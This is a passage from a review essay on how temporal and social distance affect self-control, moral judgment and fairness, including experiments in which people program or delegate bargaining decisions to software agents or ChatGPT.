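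But people do not treat their future selves quite like strangers. In *Are Future Selves Really Treated Like Others?*, Molouki (2017) notes that in a later report of the group experiments, people gave their future selves as much unpleasant work as they gave a stranger only if they expected to change groups. If they expected to stay, they gave their future selves less. In separate experiments, Molouki asked people to allocate money to their future selves or to others, and varied how needy, deserving, likeable and similar the recipient seemed. These qualities affected both kinds of allocation in much the same way, but future selves received more even after Molouki controlled for all four.

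### Waiting on someone else's behalf

Present bias may apply only to a person's own pleasures. *Intertemporal prosocial behavior*, a 2024 review, describes an experiment in which people divided paid work over three weeks, for themselves and for others. According to the review, they gave disproportionate weight to immediate rewards when they chose for themselves, but not when they chose for others or traded their own interests against someone else's.

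In the formula, β was close to 1 for other people. Someone deciding this evening whether a friend should go to the gym would then compare the full 10 with the full 6 and send the friend. The same person deciding a week ahead about their own evening would compare 5 with 3 and reach the same answer. Choosing in advance and choosing for someone else would therefore look alike, as Pronin and colleagues found, even if neither made people think more abstractly.

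Results from experiments on money are less consistent. Ziegler and Tunney (2012), in *Decisions for Others Become Less Impulsive the Further Away They Are*, gave 70 students 450 choices about imaginary money, such as whether they, their mother, a cousin or a stranger should accept $500 now or wait six months for $1,000. The researchers used the answers to estimate *k*, the rate at which students discounted delayed money, for each relationship. The students were most impatient when choosing for themselves and most patient when choosing for strangers. They treated best friends much like close family, so familiarity seems to have mattered more than kinship.

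By contrast, *Standing in Your Peer's Shoes Hurts Your Feats*, a 2016 study, found that people gave more impatient answers when they took a peer's perspective than when they answered for themselves. The study attributes an earlier conflicting result to the word "should" in the questions, because people who hear it tend to give the answer that sounds virtuous. Ziegler and Tunney also used "should", but they used it in the questions about the students themselves too, so it can't easily explain why the answers for self and stranger differed.

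A better explanation may be that the 2016 study asked what advice a peer would give rather than what would be good for the peer. Stone and colleagues found a similar difference between what students predicted a friend would do and what they chose for that friend.

Theory does not settle the direction either. O'Connell, Christakou and colleagues (2013), in *The role of empathy in choosing rewards from another's perspective*, reasoned that a delayed reward loses value because it is hard to imagine how much the recipient will enjoy it. A stranger's enjoyment is even harder to imagine, so they predicted that people would choose less patiently for strangers. Ziegler and Tunney also assume that a stranger's feelings are hard to share, but they think this mainly weakens the pull of the immediate reward. Both effects could be real, and which is stronger may depend on how tempting the immediate reward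 is.

### Present bias, absent temptations and abstract thinking

Several of these experiments do not separate present bias, salience and abstraction, three causes that researchers often treat as one. Present bias concerns when the pleasure arrives. Salience concerns how strongly a temptation holds a person's attention, which depends on whether they can see it, smell it or picture it vividly. Abstraction concerns whether people think about purposes or details. Researchers have also used weaker short-term temptation to explain how people program self-driving cars.

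Salience and abstraction are especially easy to confuse, because an absent cake is both less tempting and imagined in less detail, but one can change without the other. Hershfield (2011) describes experiments in which children found it easier to wait for a treat if they thought about "cool" properties, such as a marshmallow's shape and colour, instead of its taste. Shape and colour are concrete details, so the children could resist the marshmallow without thinking about it abstractly. Milkman and colleagues cite work by Fujita and colleagues in which abstract thinking helped people to choose what they thought they should. That work shows that abstract thinking can help when an experimenter induces it, but not that a delay induces enough of it to matter.

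An experiment could separate the causes by varying them independently. Hungry participants would make a binding choice between chocolate cake and fruit salad. Half would eat in two minutes and half at the same hour the next day. The cake would be on the table for half of each group, and for the other half it would be only a name on a card. Beforehand, some participants would write about why people keep in touch with friends and others about how they do it, which encourages abstract or concrete thinking without mentioning food. The three explanations predict different results:

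| Explanation | Effect of eating tomorrow | Effect of hiding the cake | Effect of writing about "why" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias | More fruit | None | None |
| Salience | None | More fruit | None |
| Abstraction | More fruit, if the delay makes thinking more abstract | None | More fruit |

Present bias and abstraction both predict that the delay will matter, so the experiment would also need to check whether the writing task changes the delay's effect. If delay works by making people think abstractly, it should make little difference among people who are already thinking about purposes. If it works through present bias, it should make the same difference after either writing task.

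The experiment would need nearly 800 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent in the share choosing fruit. It would need about 3,100 to detect a 10-point difference in how much delay affects choices under the two writing tasks. In the grocery data, three extra days changed the share of fresh food by less than one percentage point, so using tempting food and hungry participants would matter as much as sample size.

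## How distance affects moral principles and fairness

People who choose a film or a meal in advance tend to pick what they think they should have. Distance might also strengthen moral principles, since people think they should follow those too. Construal level theory predicts this. *Morality and psychological distance* explains that values and moral rules are usually abstract and general, so people rely on them more when they judge or plan for remote situations.

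The opposite prediction is just as natural. Most people care more about a neighbour than about a stranger on another continent, and if concern for others depends on closeness, distance should weaken it. Suppose a trader is going to cheat a customer in a distant country next year. Under the first prediction, an observer will judge this more harshly than the same trick in the local market tomorrow, because the observer thinks "cheating" and overlooks any excuse. Under the second, the observer will mind less, because they don't know the customer.

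### Offences with an excuse

Eyal, Liberman and Trope (2008), in *Judging near and distant virtue and vice*, tested the first prediction with stories that pair an offence with details that make it harmless. A brother and sister have sex, but they use contraception and agree to do it only once. A family eats its dead dog. A woman cuts up an old national flag and cleans the house with it. Someone who thinks abstractly should give more weight to the moral principle each act violates than to the excusing details, and so judge the act more harshly.

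The first study looked at how people described the acts. As *The effects of psychological distance on spontaneous justice inferences* explains, participants could call the cleaning "desecrating a national symbol" or "cutting a flag into rags", and they chose the moral description more often when the act was further in the future. Three studies of judgement followed:

- 58 people judged three offences that would happen either tomorrow or in a year.
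- 40 people judged six offences, either from their own viewpoint or from that of a specific person they knew.
- 47 people rated good deeds with a less flattering side, such as a fashion company that gives to the poor and sells more clothes as a result. The deeds would happen either tomorrow or in a year.

Distance made the judgements more extreme in every study. The effects were probably around 0.7 or 0.8 standard deviations, since a team that later repeated the studies chose samples large enough to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting effects of the original size. But with 40 people in two equal groups, a difference is significant only above about 0.64 standard deviations, so the smallest study could not have reported a modest effect even if there was one.

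*Moral concerns are greater for temporally distant events* (Agerström and Björklund, 2009) applied the idea to people's own intentions. In its five experiments, helping someone else conflicted with a selfish motive. People thinking about the distant future said they were more likely to help and would feel guiltier about being selfish. They were also more likely to commit themselves to helping.

A companion paper, *Temporal Distance and Moral Concerns* (2009), examined how people judge others. In an analysis of about 137 participants and two scenarios, misbehaviour seemed more wrong and provoked more anger when it was distant in time. The reported significance levels imply effect sizes of at least 0.4.

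*So much for morality* (Oredsson, 2009), a press release about Agerström's dissertation, says that nearly 1,000 people took part in the research as a whole. They considered matters such as giving blood, sorting rubbish and helping a friend move house on the sunniest day of summer. Half imagined the near future, and half a time 10 to 30 years away.

People may readily promise to give blood in ten years because nobody is likely to hold them to it, or because they expect to have more free time by then. Neither explanation requires abstract thinking. However, Agerström and Björklund found the effect of distance mainly among people with strong moral values, and the low chance of being held to a promise would not obviously produce that pattern on its own.

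Nordhall and Agerström (2013), in *Future-Oriented People Show Stronger Moral Concerns*, instead studied people who habitually think about the future. These people judged others' offences more harshly than people who live for present pleasures did (a correlation of size .25 among 132 people) and felt more committed to moral rules (.23 among 119). These correlations account for only 5 or 6 per cent of the variation. Future-oriented people also tend to be more conscientious, which could explain the differences, so the results provide little evidence about distance itself.

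### Different answers in Israel, America and Serbia

In *Commentary on Žeželj and Jokić (2014)*, Gong and Medin write that they meant their 2012 research to extend the work of Eyal and colleagues, but unexpectedly found the opposite. They first tried to change construal level directly by having American students answer a chain of questions about either why they should stay healthy, to encourage abstract thinking, or how they could do so, to encourage concrete thinking. The students who answered the "how" questions then judged the offences more harshly than those who answered the "why" questions.

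*Construal Level Theory and Moral Judgments* (Mårtensson, 2017), a review of 24 articles, reports that all five of Gong and Medin's experiments went against the theory. The last experiment repeated the comparison between tomorrow and next year with 36 people, who judged offences more harshly when they were set tomorrow.

Žeželj and Jokić (2014), in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, tried to settle the matter with students in Belgrade. They preregistered four experiments, used the original materials, and then combined their data with those of the other laboratories. In this table, a positive effect means that distance or abstract thinking made judgements more extreme, as the theory predicts:

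| What varied | People in Belgrade | Effect in Belgrade | People in all laboratories | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offences tomorrow or next year | 116 | −0.06 | 210 | −0.07 |
| Good deeds tomorrow or next year | 84 | −0.26 | 131 | 0.06 |
| Offences from one's own or another's viewpoint | 105 | 0.62 | 145 | 0.62 |
| "How" or "why" questions beforehand | 48 | −0.68 | 163 | −0.34 |

Delay had no consistent effect. The combined figure for offences is close to zero because the Israelis were harsher about offences set next year, the Americans were harsher about those set tomorrow, and the Serbians made no clear distinction. The students in Belgrade rated the use of the flag slightly acceptable on average, so they may have held no principle against it for distance to strengthen. The dog story did offend them, but they were, if anything, harsher when the family would eat the dog tomorrow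 (p = .052).

The lack of an effect is less surprising now that Calderon and colleagues have found that delay hardly changes how abstractly people think. The results from the "how" and "why" questions are harder to dismiss, because these questions act directly on how people think, without relying on distance, and the effect was the opposite of what the theory predicts. The combined effect may be larger than Žeželj and Jokić report, since their group averages give about −0.46.

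Only the change of viewpoint had the predicted effect. The true effect in Belgrade could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.0, a much wider range than the paper gives, but it is probably real. It may not show what Eyal and colleagues thought, though, because participants in the distant condition judged the act while thinking of somebody they knew. If they believed that person was more easily shocked than they were, they would give a harsher answer without changing their own view.

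### Thinking about why someone did it

Eyal and colleagues replied in the same set of commentaries. They suggested that asking "why" about an offence might have the opposite effect to the one researchers intended, by drawing attention to the circumstances instead of the rule. Someone who asks why the siblings slept together may think that they loved each other, or that they had made sure they were alone.

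They tested this on 83 students, asking some to consider why the person had acted and others to consider how. Those who considered how were slightly harsher (p = .079). Those who considered why said they had thought more about the circumstances (p = .011) and less about the moral value. The moral value result is uncertain because the paper reports the same test statistic for it as for the harshness result but a different p-value (.043), so at least one figure must be wrong.

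The explanation is plausible, but Eyal and colleagues proposed it after seeing the results, and their new experiment differed from the ones the explanation was meant to cover. The earlier participants had answered questions about their health, and it is not clear why thinking about the reasons for exercise would lead someone to look for the siblings' reasons.

Žeželj and Jokić made a similar point in their rejoinder and called for a test that begins with an unrelated topic. They also had 107 students rate good deeds. Students who considered why someone had acted rated the deeds slightly less virtuous than students who considered how did (p = .089), but the two groups did not differ reliably in how much they thought about values or circumstances.

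Gong and Medin also suggest that American students may have heard the mitigating details as poor excuses, in which case paying attention to them would make the offence look worse. Delay may also affect feelings independently of how abstractly people think. They point out that none of the studies of delay they discuss checked whether the delay had made people think more abstractly.

Eyal and colleagues could not firmly explain why changing the viewpoint worked and delay did not. They suggested that the offences violated values that protect the group, such as purity and authority, and that social distance brings these values to mind more than delay does. But the theory treats all kinds of distance as equivalent, so this difference between social distance and delay would be a new assumption.

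Mårtensson counts 13 articles that link abstract thinking or distance to stronger moral judgement and only two that found the reverse. That count is weak evidence for the theory because positive results are easier to publish, and the preregistered experiments in Belgrade supported the theory in only one of four cases.

### Wrongs committed long ago and far away

*Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (Fessler, Barrett and colleagues, 2015) tests the second prediction more broadly. It starts from the idea that condemning people can lead to conflict with them and their allies, but also deters others from mistreating the person who condemns and makes that person look like a good partner. Those benefits mostly come from condemning people nearby, so evolution should have made remote wrongs trouble people less than nearby ones.

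Researchers interviewed 237 adults in five small-scale societies, including Tsimane' and Shuar communities in South America and a Fijian village, and in a Ukrainian village and urban California. Participants heard seven stories about serious wrongs with little excuse, such as a man beating his wife or bribing a witness to lie. They rated each act from "extremely bad" to "extremely good", then rated it again as if it had happened long ago, and again as if it had happened far away in another society.

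People in all seven societies judged the acts less bad when they were distant in either way, though usually still bad. The Ukrainian villagers changed their ratings a lot, the Fijians only a little, and the Californians were in between.

The shift toward leniency is consistent, but the method probably exaggerated its size. Fessler and colleagues analysed only acts that a person had first rated "bad" or "extremely bad". Someone who started at the bottom of the scale could move only upwards, so careless or random answers would also look like leniency. Everyone considered the distant versions after the original, which may have suggested that the ratings ought to change. People could also have excused an act "in another society" because of different customs there rather than distance. Fessler and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have been reporting the views of people in the other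 time or place, but think this unlikely because the changes varied so much from story to story.

Even with these problems, the results are some evidence against the claim that distance generally makes people judge more harshly. According to Oredsson, Agerström assumed that distance into the past would affect judgment in the same way as distance into the future, and concluded that a criminal should want to be convicted as soon as possible, before people came to judge the crime more harshly. Fessler and colleagues found that people judged old crimes less harshly. Both sets of findings could still be correct for the cases they cover, because an old crime is over, while one planned for ten years from now can still be prevented.

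### Giving when nobody can see

People give up very little when they judge an act, but being fair often costs money. The dictator game directly measures how much money people will give up to be fair. One person divides a sum with another who can't refuse, so fear of rejection can't explain a generous offer.

de Melo and colleagues describe an experiment by Hoffman, McCabe and Smith in which neither the recipients nor the experimenters could identify the giver. People offered much less under these conditions than when they were identifiable. De Melo and colleagues cite this as evidence that psychological distance reduces fairness, along with studies in which people offered more to friends and others close to them in their social networks.

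Hiding a giver's identity from the experimenter removes an audience whose opinion the giver may care about, but it doesn't make the recipient more distant from the giver. The experiment therefore supports the idea that people are fair partly to protect their reputation. It is weaker evidence that they care less about remote people.

The studies of friends come closer to the second prediction, but people may be generous to friends because friends can return the favour. In the ultimatum games of Osiński and colleagues, proposers offered more to people they were closer to, but the smallest offer that responders would accept did not rise with closeness. Proposers who offered friends more only because they feared a refusal would therefore have been mistaken, so real concern for friends is a more likely explanation, though not the only possible one.

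Distance from the person responsible can also reduce blame. De Melo and colleagues describe research by Bazerman and colleagues in which consumers were less angry about a large increase in the price of a drug when the company acted through an intermediary. The principle against overcharging sick people was the same in both cases, but consumers seem to have given it less weight when the company acted indirectly.

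Closeness may affect what people do more than what they approve of. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, 240 people considered 24 dilemmas. Some said whether an action was acceptable, and others said whether they would do it. Their relationship to the potential victim influenced the second group's answers more than the first's. Studies in which people only rate offences may therefore underestimate how much closeness affects choices.

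### Refusing an unfair offer for someone else

Both anger and principle can lead people to refuse unfair offers. If people refuse mainly out of anger, they should refuse less often when deciding for a stranger, whose loss makes them less angry. If they refuse on principle, they should refuse as often for a stranger as for themselves.

In an experiment by Civai and colleagues, unfair offers to someone else aroused people less than unfair offers to themselves, but they refused both about as often. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, people were less inclined to refuse unfair offers when social distance was greater. The first result deserves a little more weight because the money was real.

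The results of Civai and colleagues could mean that a principle of fairness takes over when anger fades, but they could also mean that people care less about both an insult to a stranger and the stranger's money. Someone who feels that an unfair offer of $3 is an insult worth $4 will refuse it. If both count for half as much when the offer is to a stranger, the insult is worth $2 and the money $1.50, so they will still refuse. Refusals would fall only if the insult lost a larger share of its weight than the money did, which could be what happened with the students in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

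Skin conductance can't show which explanation is right, because it measures how aroused people are but not whether they are angry or how much they want the recipient to have the money. In a better test, researchers would also ask participants how much of their own money they would give up for the recipient. If participants valued the recipient's money almost as much as their own, felt much less angry, and still refused, a principle would be the more likely reason.

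### When both predictions hold

Distance from a temptation and distance from the person affected can have opposite effects. Suppose someone can either keep $10 or have $20 go to somebody else. If they value a friend's dollar at 60 cents and a stranger's at 30, they will give the money to a friend, because the $20 is worth $12 to them, but not to a stranger, because it is then worth only $6.

Suppose all the payments will come in a year. If present bias affects only people's own rewards, as one experiment on paid work suggested, the delay might reduce the value this person places on their own $10 to $5 and leave the stranger's $6 unchanged. They would then give to the stranger. Delay has made this person more generous, while social distance has made them less generous, without any change in how abstractly they think.

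Real choices sometimes follow this pattern. Mårtensson describes an experiment by Yi and colleagues in which people discounted others' rewards less steeply, relative to their own, when the rewards were further in the future.

Mårtensson also finds opposite effects of distance in the work of Pronin and colleagues. People made more virtuous decisions for their future selves and for others than for their present selves when their main motive was personal gain, but they were more virtuous in the present when it was sympathy. Distance seems to have weakened whichever feeling was strongest.

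Early on, construal level theory allowed for opposite effects, but in a different form. A conference paper, *The Influence of Temporal and Spatial Distance on Moral Judgment*, argued that justice is abstract and caring for particular people is concrete, so distance should make people give more weight to justice and less to care. It reported that delay had this effect. However, *Temporal Distance and Morality* (Agerström, 2009) reports that the prediction failed in general, because only women became more concerned with justice. *The influence of temporal distance on justice and care morality* (Agerström, Björklund and Allwood, 2010) also reports the shift for women. The theory does not explain why men should differ, though Agerström suggested that men and women might think of justice and care at different levels of abstraction.

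Mårtensson reviews a later version of the theory, in which Giacomantonio and colleagues proposed that abstract thinking strengthens whatever social motives a person already has. They found that thinking abstractly made cooperative people more cooperative and self-interested people less cooperative. This fits Agerström and Björklund's finding that delay mainly affected people with strong moral values.

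The flexibility is acceptable as long as researchers measure people's motives beforehand. Otherwise they could explain any result by deciding afterwards which motive had been stronger. It also leads to a disagreement with Pronin and colleagues about whether a kind person becomes kinder when deciding from a distance. The person should become kinder if distance strengthens existing values, but less kind if the kindness came from sympathy and distance weakens feelings.

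The version by Giacomantonio and colleagues predicts that distance will make people refuse unfair offers more often only if they already value fairness. If distance instead weakens feelings, people should refuse less often when anger fades faster than the appeal of the money, and more often when the appeal fades faster. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to ask people how much they value fairness before showing them any offers, then measure their anger and how much they want the money.

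## Programming an agent to bargain

Research on bargaining through machines grew out of a practical problem in computer science. Testing an online market or an automated negotiator on people is slow and expensive, so researchers asked non-experts, often students, to write programs to take the place of human participants. This works only if the programs behave as people do. Lin (2010) found that expert-built negotiators outperformed people in the same situations in which they outperformed the non-experts' programs. Mash, Lin and Sarne, in *Peer-Design Agents for Reliably Evaluating Distribution of Outcomes in Environments Involving People*, found that the programs also reproduced the spread of behaviour in a population well. But Chalamish, Sarne and Kraus (2008), in *Programming Agents as a Means of Capturing Self-Strategy*, warned that people do not find it straightforward to reproduce their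 own strategies, even for simple everyday tasks.

### Programs and the people who write them

A game about trading coloured chips produced one of the largest differences between people and programs. In *The Influence of Social Dependencies on Decision-Making* (2004), Grosz, Kraus and colleagues had groups of four cross a board towards a goal square. Each move used up a chip of the matching colour, so players who lacked a colour had to get it from someone else. Promises were not binding, so a player could agree to a swap and then send nothing.

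In one version, one player already held every chip needed to reach the goal, so any trade that player made was a favour to the others. Only 11 per cent of people in this position stayed out of trading altogether, compared with 81 per cent of the programs that students had written. The programs also reached the goal less often. When all four players needed help, an average of about 2.5 people per group succeeded, compared with 1.2 programs.

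These results don't show that people become less helpful when they write a program, because the programmers and the players were different students. Only 11 of the 23 programming teams produced something that could play, and each program played with three copies of itself. A swap that a person recognises as reasonable may also be hard to write as a rule. Some teams worked from a scoring rule that rewarded players when others did well. This rule made people more helpful when they played in person, but the programs written under it were no different from the rest.

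Writing a program can also change the programmer's own strategy. In *Can Agent Development Affect Developer's Strategy?*, Elmalech, Sarne and Agmon (2014) used a one-player game in which people click on three doors to earn random amounts. Switching doors uses up a click, and a neglected door shrinks until it vanishes. All the doors pay the same on average, and players have 50 unpaid clicks to explore them first, so switching in the paid half is a waste. People tend to switch anyway, to keep all the doors available. Among students who simply played, 32 per cent never switched in the paid half, compared with 65 per cent of students who had just written a program for the game.

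The programs did about as well as their makers did afterwards, so the improvement seems to have come during the programming. Describing a strategy in words had no such effect, although the people in that test came from an online labour market and mostly weren't programmers. *Peer designed agents* (2014) reports that programming changed people's strategies in a second game too. Nobody else's money was at stake in the game with the doors, so its results aren't evidence about fairness. But they suggest that a program may differ from its maker's earlier choices because the maker has thought of a better strategy, not because the maker wants a machine to behave differently from a person.

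Azaria, Richardson and colleagues (2014), in *Automated agents' behavior in the Trust-Revenge game in comparison to other cultures*, asked whether programs written by non-experts behave like people in a game where players can trust a partner and take revenge if the partner lets them down. According to de Melo and colleagues, research on this game by Azaria's group found that people trusted as much through programs as in person, and took slightly more revenge through programs. Programs played only against programs and people only against people, so the extra revenge could have come from programming an agent or from facing one.

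### Larger offers

De Melo and colleagues used a form instead of code, so that instructing an agent would not require programming skill. Their participants were Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first three experiments, each person played one ultimatum game and one impunity game, with 20 lottery tickets and a $30 prize in each. Some played directly and others gave instructions to an agent. Some believed that they faced another participant, and others that they faced a computer agent acting for one. In fact, a script made every reply, and participants waited 30 to 45 seconds while the website appeared to match them with someone.

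All 197 people in the first experiment were proposers. Those who made their offers directly gave away 6.39 tickets on average, and those who programmed an agent gave away 7.22. The difference is about 0.29 standard deviations and only just statistically significant (p = .043). The data are compatible with an increase of between almost zero and about 1.6 tickets.

*Do As I Say, Not As I Do* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2016) had earlier reported averages of 6.33 and 7.09 tickets from 194 people. The samples and results are so similar that the two papers probably describe largely the same data, so they shouldn't count as separate findings. Extra analysis in the earlier paper found that the increase didn't differ reliably between the two games (p = .489), although a proposer in the impunity game loses nothing if the offer is refused. This is some evidence that people were not just programming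 their agents to play safe.

The 2016 paper also measured how cooperative people were before they played. Cooperative people offered more tickets than the others (8.01 against 5.41), but the effect of programming an agent did not differ reliably between the two groups (p = .117). One version of construal level theory proposes that deciding at a distance strengthens the values people already hold, in which case programming an agent should have affected cooperative people more. With 194 participants, though, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

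The two papers explain the larger offers differently. The first proposes that people see an agent as a lasting representative that will meet many others, so they protect their reputation by making the agent fair. The second argues that this is unlikely, because participants were anonymous and met each partner only once. It argues instead that programming makes people consider every situation that might arise and look for one rule to cover them all, and that social norms supply such a rule.

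Participants had been just as anonymous in the first paper, so its explanation was already doubtful. The second explanation doesn't fit proposers very well either, because a proposer names one number, whether directly or through an agent, and has no list of cases to reconcile. It fits responders better, since they have to decide about every possible offer.

### More refusals, with and without a machine

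Responders changed more than proposers did. In the second experiment, 198 people received an unfair offer of 2 or 3 tickets out of 20. Those with an agent had already marked "accept" or "refuse" for every possible offer. They accepted 39 per cent of the unfair offers, compared with 62 per cent among people who answered directly. These figures combine both games. People accepted fewer of these offers in the ultimatum game (32 per cent) than in the impunity game (69 per cent).

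The third experiment, with 300 people, tested whether the agent mattered. It added a group who had no agent but filled in the same kind of form, reporting their decisions in advance as in the strategy method. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch tried a different control with 145 people in *Increasing Fairness by Delegating Decisions to Autonomous Agents* (2017). Some participants gave their instructions to another participant instead of a machine. This representative had no stake in the result, because all the tickets went to the principal.

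The table gives the percentage of unfair offers that people accepted:

| Experiment | Directly | Through a machine agent | In advance, with no agent | Through a human representative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, 2018 paper | 62 | 39 | | |
| Third experiment, 2018 paper | 60 | 45 | 46 | |
| 2017 paper | 53 | 37 | | 38 |

Stating decisions in advance for every case was enough to produce the extra refusals, even without a machine. Whether the machine had any additional effect is less certain. In the third experiment, the gap between people with an agent and people with only a form was one percentage point, but the true gap could plausibly be about 10 points in either direction. The comparison between human and machine representatives is even less precise.

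The controls also don't show which aspect of deciding in advance matters. Everyone who filled in a form decided earlier, decided about offers that might never come, and saw a poor offer on the same list as an equal one. Any of these could have made people stricter. For instance, an offer of 3 tickets may look worse a few lines above an offer of 10. A fairly simple experiment could separate these effects by asking some people in advance about a single offer and giving others the full list after the real offer had arrived.

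Refusing may also feel like a smaller sacrifice on a form, because the low offer may never come. Suppose a responder thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of being offered 3 tickets. Marking "refuse" gives up 0.3 tickets on average, while turning down a real offer gives up all 3. If people get some satisfaction from taking a stand even when the offer never comes, they should refuse more often on a form than when facing a real offer, and less often if the experimenter tells them that low offers are common. None of these experiments tested the second prediction.

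The result is hard to reconcile with other research on the strategy method. De Melo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues, in which deciding in advance was associated with larger offers and more refusals. But in the studies of punishment that Brandts and Charness collected, people were harsher when they decided on the spot, and the 2026 experiment with over 8,000 participants found no change in refusals of unfair offers. The machine can't explain this conflict, since de Melo and colleagues' own control produced the same refusals without one. They found a fall of 14 to 23 points in all three experiments, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Something about their form or their lottery tickets may matter, or the true effect may be much smaller than their samples suggest.

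The format of the questions could be part of the explanation, but the evidence conflicts. De Melo and colleagues describe work by Blount and Bazerman in which people became more concerned with fairness when they considered offers one at a time rather than all together. In the $10 game that Brandts and Charness report, however, going through specific offers made people more lenient than naming a minimum.

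### Tougher sellers

The fourth experiment replaced the single offer with a negotiation. Each of 96 participants tried to sell a batch of mobile phones, bargaining over the price, the warranty and the length of the financing contract. The best possible deal was worth 760 points to the seller, and points were converted into lottery tickets. The buyer, another script, began with an offer worth 30 points and had raised it to only 140 by the sixth and final round. Sellers didn't know when the negotiation would end, and they got nothing without an agreement.

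Sellers who taught an agent by responding to example offers held out for more than sellers who negotiated in person:

| | In person | Through an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reached an agreement | 44% | 23% |
| Reduction in demands from first to last round | 266 points | 80 points |
| Final demand | 307 points | 484 points |

The difference in agreements amounts to about ten people, but the difference in concessions is large and statistically much stronger.

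The two groups may have differed because they saw different offers. Sellers who negotiated in person met only the stingy buyer. Those who taught an agent saw three examples in each round, from a stingy buyer, a moderate one and a generous one. By the sixth round the generous example was worth 405 points. A seller who has seen it has good reason to think that the buyer might offer more later, and to tell the agent to wait. The stingy examples matched the real offers exactly, so the answers could be compared directly, but people gave those answers while they could also see the better offers.

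Sellers also expected their agent to work out some answers for itself, unlike the agents in the ultimatum and impunity games. That may have affected what they taught it.

### How distant the other player felt

Distance could make people fairer by strengthening their principles or less fair by weakening their concern for others. In the second experiment, De Melo and colleagues tried to measure distance with eight questions about the other player, each answered on a scale from 1 to 7. People with an agent averaged 3.20 and people who played directly averaged 2.70, a difference of about half a standard deviation. They interpret the higher score as greater distance. They conclude that programming an agent made people fairer even though it made the other player seem more remote, so some other process must have outweighed the effect of distance.

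However, seven of the eight questions ask about closeness, such as how well participants could relate to the other player, whether the two might become close friends, and whether participants would accept the other player as a neighbour. Only the question about whether the other player would be a stranger gives a higher score for distance. To make high scores mean distance throughout, the researchers would have had to reverse the answers to the other seven, and they don't mention doing this in the paper.

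The averages raise doubts about whether high scores mean distance. If they do, averages of around 3 on a seven-point scale would mean that participants felt rather close to an anonymous person on the internet who had offered them 2 or 3 tickets out of 20. It is easier to believe that they felt fairly remote from this person, which is what the averages would mean if high scores meant closeness. In that case, programming an agent made the other player seem closer.

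This doesn't prove a mistake, because the researchers may have reversed the scores without saying so. But it would be unwise to rely much on the direction of the difference. If programming made the other player seem closer, there would be no effect of distance for another process to outweigh. The questions also cover only social distance, and none of the experiments measured whether people were thinking more abstractly. Construal level theory therefore remains an explanation that de Melo and colleagues suggested for their results but did not test.

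### Whether the agents were fairer

De Melo and colleagues call people fair if they follow a norm of offering equal splits and refusing unequal ones. They conclude that programming an agent makes people fairer. The larger offers support this most directly, because the proposer gives up tickets to someone else.

Refusals are more ambiguous. A responder who turns down 3 tickets may be defending a principle or bargaining hard for personal gain. Refusing leaves both players equal, with nothing, in the ultimatum game, but widens the gap between them from 14 tickets to 17 in the impunity game. In the negotiation, sellers did not know what the deal was worth to the buyer, so they could not judge a fair division, and a final demand of 484 points out of 760 is not obviously modest.

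De Melo and colleagues use the word "fairness" flexibly, as their treatment of Grosz and colleagues' experiment shows. They first list the experiment among the studies suggesting that people program agents to be less fair, because the programs were more demanding than people. Later they cite it to support their prediction that sellers with an agent will be more demanding, and there they count being more demanding as concern for fairness.

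Overly generous offers would help to separate fairness from toughness. Someone who objects to unequal splits might refuse 17 tickets out of 20, but a tough bargainer would accept them. People with an agent had to mark an answer for every offer from 0 to 20, including generous ones, but the paper reports only their answers to the unfair offers. A direct comparison would also need people who received a generous offer on the spot.

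The 2017 paper also argues that agents could increase social welfare, because people will reject fewer offers in the long run. The immediate effect is the opposite, since each extra refusal in the ultimatum game destroys 20 tickets. Welfare could rise only if proposers learned to expect refusals and offered more, but the scripted proposers in these experiments couldn't learn. In the first experiment, the proposers were real people, and they offered less when they believed that an agent would answer.

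The evidence comes from one team, which used small stakes and about 50 people in each combination of conditions. Participants in the 2016 paper mostly remembered whether their partner was supposed to be a person or an agent, but that doesn't show they believed it. The extra refusals deserve some confidence because they appeared in three separate experiments, while the only evidence for the larger offers is one marginal result.

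### Agents that act for somebody else

In the first experiment, people offered an average of 7.27 tickets to another person and 6.34 to an agent that represented a person. Programming an agent raised offers by about as much as this difference. In the later experiments, however, responders were just as likely to accept an unfair offer from an agent as from a person.

De Melo and colleagues attribute the lower offers to distance, but they did not measure distance among proposers. Responders' scores on the distance scale did not differ reliably between human partners and agents (2.89 against 2.97). Proposers may have offered less simply because they doubted that the tickets would reach anybody.

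People care where a machine's earnings go. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reports an experiment with 1,198 people. Participants chose the more generous of two splits about 30 per cent of the time when the partner was human, and about 24 per cent when the partner was a machine whose earnings went to a person. When no person benefited, this fell to between 9 and 13 per cent. Participants who were told nothing about the earnings chose the generous split 14 per cent of the time, much as if nobody would benefit. Of 160 earlier studies that von Schenk and colleagues examined, 132 had left this information out. Much of the evidence that people treat machines less fairly is therefore a poor guide to how they treat a machine that represents someone.

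Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, made it clear who benefited from ChatGPT's decisions. In their main experiment, 2,905 people played five games in which ChatGPT could decide for a participant, who still received the payoff. In the ultimatum game, proposers offered 4.81 on average when a person would respond and 4.53 when ChatGPT would, a fall of about 6 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent in de Melo and colleagues' experiment. In a separate trust game, 74 per cent of people trusted a human partner, but only 62 per cent trusted ChatGPT acting for one.

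The lowest offer responders would accept also rose slightly when they faced ChatGPT, from 4.12 to 4.17, but this change is too small to matter much in practice. Overall, people made choices that reduced earnings when they faced ChatGPT, even when it had taken over at random rather than by their partner's choice, so resentment of people who hand over their decisions can't be the whole explanation. Participants also thought the AI was less trustworthy and less cooperative than a person, and said they cared less about equality when it was deciding.

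People treated ChatGPT no better in groups where it took account of its principal's answers to seven questions, such as whether the principal preferred fairness or efficiency. But when people couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or a person was deciding, they behaved much as they did towards a person, even though they expected others to be using ChatGPT. This gives principals a reason not to disclose that they are using an agent, and people did delegate slightly more decisions when nobody would know (41 per cent against 38).

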